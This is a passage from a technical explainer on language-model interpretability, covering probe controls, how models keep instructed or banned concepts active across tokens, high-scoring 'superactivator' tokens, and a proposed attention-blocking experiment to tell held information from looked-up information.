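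Successful probes also need a control. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) tested image models on drawings of two faces. Probes recovered the faces' position, size and skin colour equally well from a trained network and from one with random weights, so success on those properties is not evidence of what the trained network learned.

### Concepts held on instruction

Models can also keep a concept active during an unrelated task. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. In the middle of the word "crookedly", "orange" was the lens's top word across a range of layers. In the last few layers, the readout switched to the rest of "crookedly". When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared at the same token, followed by "seven" in later layers.

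The copied sentence has nothing to do with fruit or arithmetic, so the concept must have come from the instruction through attention. Without an instruction, target concepts almost never appeared. However, the larger test counted a trial as successful if the concept ranked first at even one layer on one copied token, so it shows that the concept was active at some point, but not that the model held it throughout.

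Word lists show more clearly what lasts. Gurnee and colleagues had the model read lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which of the words ranked among the lens's top 25. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read were in the top 25 at a time across the middle layers combined, and only one or two at any single layer. Older words dropped out, although their keys and values were still in the cache.

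When the list used words from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. The model seems to have held the category rather than the individual words. When the list changed from animals to colours, the colours displaced most of the animals within a few words. This matches the persistence scores in shuffled documents, where features faded once the text changed subject.

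Training after pretraining also affects how early a concept appears. On the Tylenol prompt, the researchers applied the lens to the user's remark that the pain was gone. In the fully trained model, "safe" ranked near the top after the normal dose and "dangerous" after the overdose. In the base model, which had only been pretrained, the top words in both cases were ordinary ones such as "pain" and "now". On similar prompts, the base model gave much the same replies as the fully trained model, but related concepts mostly appeared only once the reply began.

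### Concepts the model must not mention

An instruction to avoid a topic gives a model a different reason to keep information about it, since the model may need to recognize what it must not say. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) tested this with 17 concepts in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, named after a psychology experiment in which people told not to think of a white bear found the thought hard to avoid. A typical prompt asks Llama-3.1-8B to describe an arctic environment without mentioning a white bear. For each concept, the researchers trained linear probes and compared their scores on the same request with and without the ban.

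At the last token, the ban raised the probe's average score from 0.39 to 0.67 at layer 3, but the difference shrank in deeper layers. When the researchers averaged the residual stream over all tokens, the score at layer 1 rose from 0.16 to 0.79 and stayed elevated in nearly every layer.

The average includes the words "white bear" in the instruction, so it can be high even if no later token represents the concept. The last-token result is better evidence of persistence, but the example prompt ends with the ban, so its last token comes right after "bear". To check whether the name alone was responsible, Ramnauth and Scassellati replaced it with a description ("a large white mammal living in arctic regions"). Scores still rose in Llama, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. This shows that the models connect the description with the concept, but the average includes the description too.

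Scores were generally highest when the prompt asked for the concept, lower when it banned the concept, and lowest when it did neither. Banning a concept generally made it less active than asking for it did, which is the opposite of what the strongest form of the white bear effect would predict.

Average attention to the concept's tokens was slightly lower under a ban than under a request, but some heads in the middle layers attended to them more. Those heads may check the banned words as the model writes. The evidence is correlational, and nobody removed the concept from the residual stream to see whether the model then broke the rule.

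In their copying task, Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the copied text, which avoids the problem of averaging over the instruction. A concept appeared there less often when the model was told to ignore it than when it was told to think about it, but more often than when it was given no instruction. With the more direct wording "don't think about", the concept reached the lens's top five for at least one copied token in nearly every trial.

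### Strong signals at a few tokens

A feature can also apply to a whole passage but be strong at only a few of its tokens. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) examined concept directions in text and image models. In one set of images, even at the layer with the clearest separation, only about 40% of the tokens labelled with a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without it. The rest scored within the range typical of images without the concept. But most images that contained the concept had at least one token with a very high score.

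Using only these high-scoring tokens also worked best for detecting concepts. On texts labelled by emotion, this method had an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 being perfect) of 0.45, compared with 0.28 for averaging over all tokens and 0.21 for using the last token. The three methods ranked in the same order on two other collections of text.

Goldberg and colleagues trace the pattern to attention heads that both look for a concept and copy it. If $s_i$ is the concept's strength at token $i$, such a head updates it to

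$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j A_{ij}\, s_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\gamma s_i s_j)}{\sum_k \exp(\gamma s_i s_k)}$$

where $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ measure how strongly the head looks for the concept and how strongly it copies it. A token with a high $s_i$ attends more to other high-scoring tokens, so it gains more. Take ten tokens with strengths of 1, 0.5 and eight zeros. With $\gamma = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, one update gives 1.48, 0.79 and 0.15. The gap between the top two grows from 0.5 to 0.70, while the gap below them grows only to 0.64. After many such updates the relative differences even out, but real models may not have enough layers to reach that point. The equation also lets every token read every other token, whereas tokens in a language model can't read later ones.

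This arrangement suits lookup because an attention head can retrieve the concept from a few tokens that represent it strongly. It also means that a feature's average over a passage, like the averages used to build the emotion vectors, can be high even if the feature is weak at most tokens.

### Blocking attention to the source

Researchers have to intervene on attention to distinguish information held in place from information looked up when needed. Gurnee and colleagues came close to making this distinction when they switched off the 1% of middle-layer heads that best copy lens directions between tokens. At the most affected layers, 67% of the lens's top 25 words stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% after they switched off random heads.

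They also injected a concept into the user's message and asked the model to report any implanted thought. With the copying heads switched off, the share of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%. These heads matter for moving concepts between tokens, but switching them off everywhere disrupts both holding and lookup, so the experiment can't separate the two.

A more specific test would block single connections. In the story about Anna, the source is the sentence that says she is furious, and the target is the token where the model predicts how she answers the phone. To block the connection, the experimenter sets the target's attention scores for the source tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, in every head and layer. The target can still attend to the garden description in between. A second run leaves the connection from source to target open and instead prevents the garden tokens from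 attending to the source.

| Blocked connection | If the model holds the anger and uses the held copies | If the model looks the anger up at the source |
|---|---|---|
| Target to source | The anger feature remains at the target | The feature disappears |
| Garden description to source | The feature disappears | The feature remains |
| Both | The feature disappears | The feature disappears |

If the feature persists when both connections are blocked, the model must have recomputed it from later text. If it persists when either one is blocked but not when both are, the model can carry it by either route.

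The result does not have to be all or nothing. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in the feature's strength at the target between this story and one in which Anna is calm. The share that depends on the blocked connection is

$$1 - \frac{\Delta_{\text{blocked}}}{\Delta_{\text{normal}}}$$

If blocking attention from the target to the source reduces the difference from 6 to 1.5, the share is 75%. Measuring Anna's predicted words in the same way would show whether the model uses the feature, without depending on having found the right direction.

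The experimenter has to choose carefully which tokens to block, because some models collect a sentence's content at its final period. Blocking only the word "furious" could leave a usable copy one token later. Blocking also changes the remaining attention weights, which still have to sum to one, so the test needs a control that blocks an irrelevant passage of the same length.

If Bogdan and Lindsey are right, a direct question about Alice relies on the tokens that describe her. Blocking the question's access to those tokens should then make the model fail, even though a probe can still read her trait at Bob's tokens. A question about who came after Alice should depend more on the copy at Bob's tokens, so preventing Bob's tokens from attending to Alice's should do more harm.
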